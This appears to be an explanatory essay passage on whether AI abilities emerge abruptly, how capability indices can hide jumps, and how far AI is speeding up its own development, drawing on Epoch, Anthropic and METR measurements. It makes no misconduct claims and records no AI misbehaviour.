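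Olsson's team measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This score changed abruptly in the same short period, and because it is continuous, a strict marking scheme can't be the cause. The model's average error over all its predictions showed only a small bump. When the team altered the architecture so that very shallow networks could form the same mechanism, those networks gained in-context learning that they otherwise never developed. So ordinary training had built a new mechanism quite suddenly, without anyone designing it.

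Another case shows that a network's performance can improve suddenly, even on a fair test, while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. Researchers trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The networks soon memorised the examples but failed on new sums for a long time, then fairly quickly learned to solve nearly all of them, a pattern known as "grokking". Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside such a network and found that a general method had been forming gradually before the improvement, while memorised answers still determined most of the output.

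By 2026 many researchers held a position between the two sides. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes nearly the same view, adding that a mixture of different tasks can also produce apparent jumps. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) still predicts that emergence comes from thresholds in the scoring, and proposes a test. Researchers would fit a curve to a continuous score for small models, use it to predict the model size at which the strict score should jump, and compare that with the observed jump. A break in the continuous score itself would count against the theory.

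The sudden appearance of induction heads during training doesn't quite refute this prediction, which is about models of different sizes. Much of the best evidence for real jumps has the same limitation, because it comes from watching one network learn. The original claim was that an ability appears when developers build a larger network.

The mechanisms matter more than the speed for the claim about superintelligence. The induction heads show that a system can acquire a new way of working through more training alone, which fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that a difference in degree can have large qualitative effects. But people already have nearly all the abilities in this dispute, such as adding numbers or unscrambling words. These abilities are evidence that large models differ from small ones, but not that either could have thoughts people can't follow.

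### What a smooth index can hide

Individual tests can jump for many reasons, so the research institute Epoch AI combines them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the number of tests as 37. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test at the same time. In the usual version of this technique, a model of capability C has an expected score of

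1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where a controls how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models take several of the same tests, the researchers can compare two models that have never taken the same one. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), they set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, by Epoch's figures.

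The formula shows how scores on one test can jump while the index rises steadily. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a sharpness of 0.3, a model at 130 scores 5%, one at 140 scores 50%, and one at 150 scores 95%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, came out in June 2024, and GPT-5, at 150, came out in August 2025. Someone watching only this test would have seen AI go from near-total failure to near-total success in 14 months, even if the index had risen at its usual pace.

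Conversely, real jumps can add up to a smooth line. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn separate skills, each of which may arrive suddenly, starting with those that are useful most often. On this account, as *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) summarises it, steady overall progress can mask abrupt changes in particular skills. If a model has 1,000 skills to learn and suddenly acquires two each night, its average score rises by 0.2 percentage points a day, and the graph looks smooth even though each skill arrived in a jump.

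An index also includes only what people have thought to test and know how to mark. If a model formed a concept that no human could understand, its score would change only if the concept also helped it answer questions people had written. The spacing of the index's scale is arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that capability has risen roughly in a straight line over time, but spacing the scale differently could turn the same data into a curve. The line's shape, whether straight or steep, is therefore weak evidence about whether superintelligence would differ in kind from human intelligence.

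The index is more useful for showing changes of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of progress. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of steps before answering. Human researchers introduced this method, and models didn't have to rewrite themselves to benefit from it.

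### How the leading models improved

The same is true of most progress in 2025 and 2026. People chose what to work on, training procedures set the weights, and developers released the result as a new model. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of one ranking in November 2026. That model was a new release that succeeded earlier versions of Claude, and the copies already in use hadn't turned themselves into it.

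Much of the progress came from more computing power. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. They attribute most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Progress has therefore come largely from steady engineering, which gives little support to the idea that AI can advance only by redesigning itself.

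AI did some of that engineering, under human direction. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* notes that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in the article, wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", though not yet self-improving AI. He is describing a step towards successor design.

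Some deployed systems do keep learning. In 2022 ByteDance described a recommendation system that updates its weights almost continuously as people watch videos or click on things. In 2025 the company Cursor said it retrains the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accept. Both systems are narrow, and engineers wrote the procedures that update them.

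The leading general models mostly do not change their weights during use, although products built on them can store notes about a user. In spring 2026, Philip Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* still treated continual learning as a possible future breakthrough. If developers achieved it and progress then became much faster, that would be some evidence that changing weights during use matters, and weaker evidence that it is necessary.

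### How much AI contributes to its own development

The most common measure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. The companies reported these figures themselves and may count AI-written code differently.

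The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it contributes to progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can check it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the project would be only about 1.7 times faster.

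Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure research more directly. The company announced it in September 2026 in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the two levels that matter most:

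- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and that none of the work measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

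This is a striking change in six months, but Anthropic produced the figure itself by having its own models rate internal messages and documents. Even when Claude "leads" a task at AL4, a person still chooses the task and oversees the work, so Claude's role is closer to that of a capable employee than a head of research.

OpenAI made a similar claim that month. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions OpenAI's update on automating research, in which the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI measured this itself too. The definition leaves out choosing the problem, which may be the hardest part of research.

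### Whether AI has made AI research faster

Researchers' own impressions tend to exaggerate the benefit of AI. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a non-profit research group, gives one reason in a report on a survey about AI use. People do extra tasks that weren't worth doing before AI made them quick. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at charts but may learn little from nine of them. The report adds that measuring speed can also understate the benefit, since AI sometimes makes more valuable work possible.

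In the spring of 2026, Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He noted that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, on the existing trend of Epoch's index. The best evidence has since shifted somewhat toward a larger speedup.

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On the simplest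 reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

In informal polls, some of Anthropic's staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The gap between that figure and 1.9 is what one would expect if AI greatly speeds up some parts of research while others, such as waiting for training runs to finish, take as long as ever.

The study is more independent than the company's own figures, but it has serious weaknesses. It used Anthropic's own index of test results. METR warned that this index favours tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces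 a response from Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that progress didn't yet depend on contributions AI made on its own. It saw signs that such contributions might soon matter more. So there is now fairly good evidence of a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, though people remain part of it. The loop runs mostly through new models and better tools, and doesn't require any model to change its own weights while in use.

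### Progress without self-modification as evidence

If a system had to modify itself to become superintelligent, progress by other means would stop short of superintelligence. It hasn't stopped yet. Each time models that developers retrain and then freeze become much better across many fields, self-modification becomes a little less likely to be necessary, because any barrier must lie at a higher level of ability. But this evidence is indirect, since it shows only that models didn't need to modify themselves to reach their current abilities.

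The clearest evidence comes from the earliest part of the record, between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch's index rose by about 24 points between the two models. For most of that period, AI wrote only a small part of the code at Anthropic, and probably at other companies. People made those gains with little help from AI, which counts against both the claim that AI must rewrite itself and the weaker claim that it must design its successors.

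The gains since then are harder to interpret because people and AI produced them together, though still with very little self-modification in the strict sense. If METR's estimates are roughly right, people working without AI would have made the same progress more slowly. The estimates don't show whether people would eventually have run out of ideas, money or researchers, which is what matters for the view that people aren't clever enough to build a superintelligence alone.

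The case that a superintelligence must modify itself would become much stronger if new models stopped improving despite more computing power and new training methods, while a system that revised its own learning rule kept improving with the same resources. The claim would be false if a model with frozen weights and a fixed scaffold came to greatly exceed people in almost every field. Even if a superintelligence had modified itself, that wouldn't show that it had needed to.
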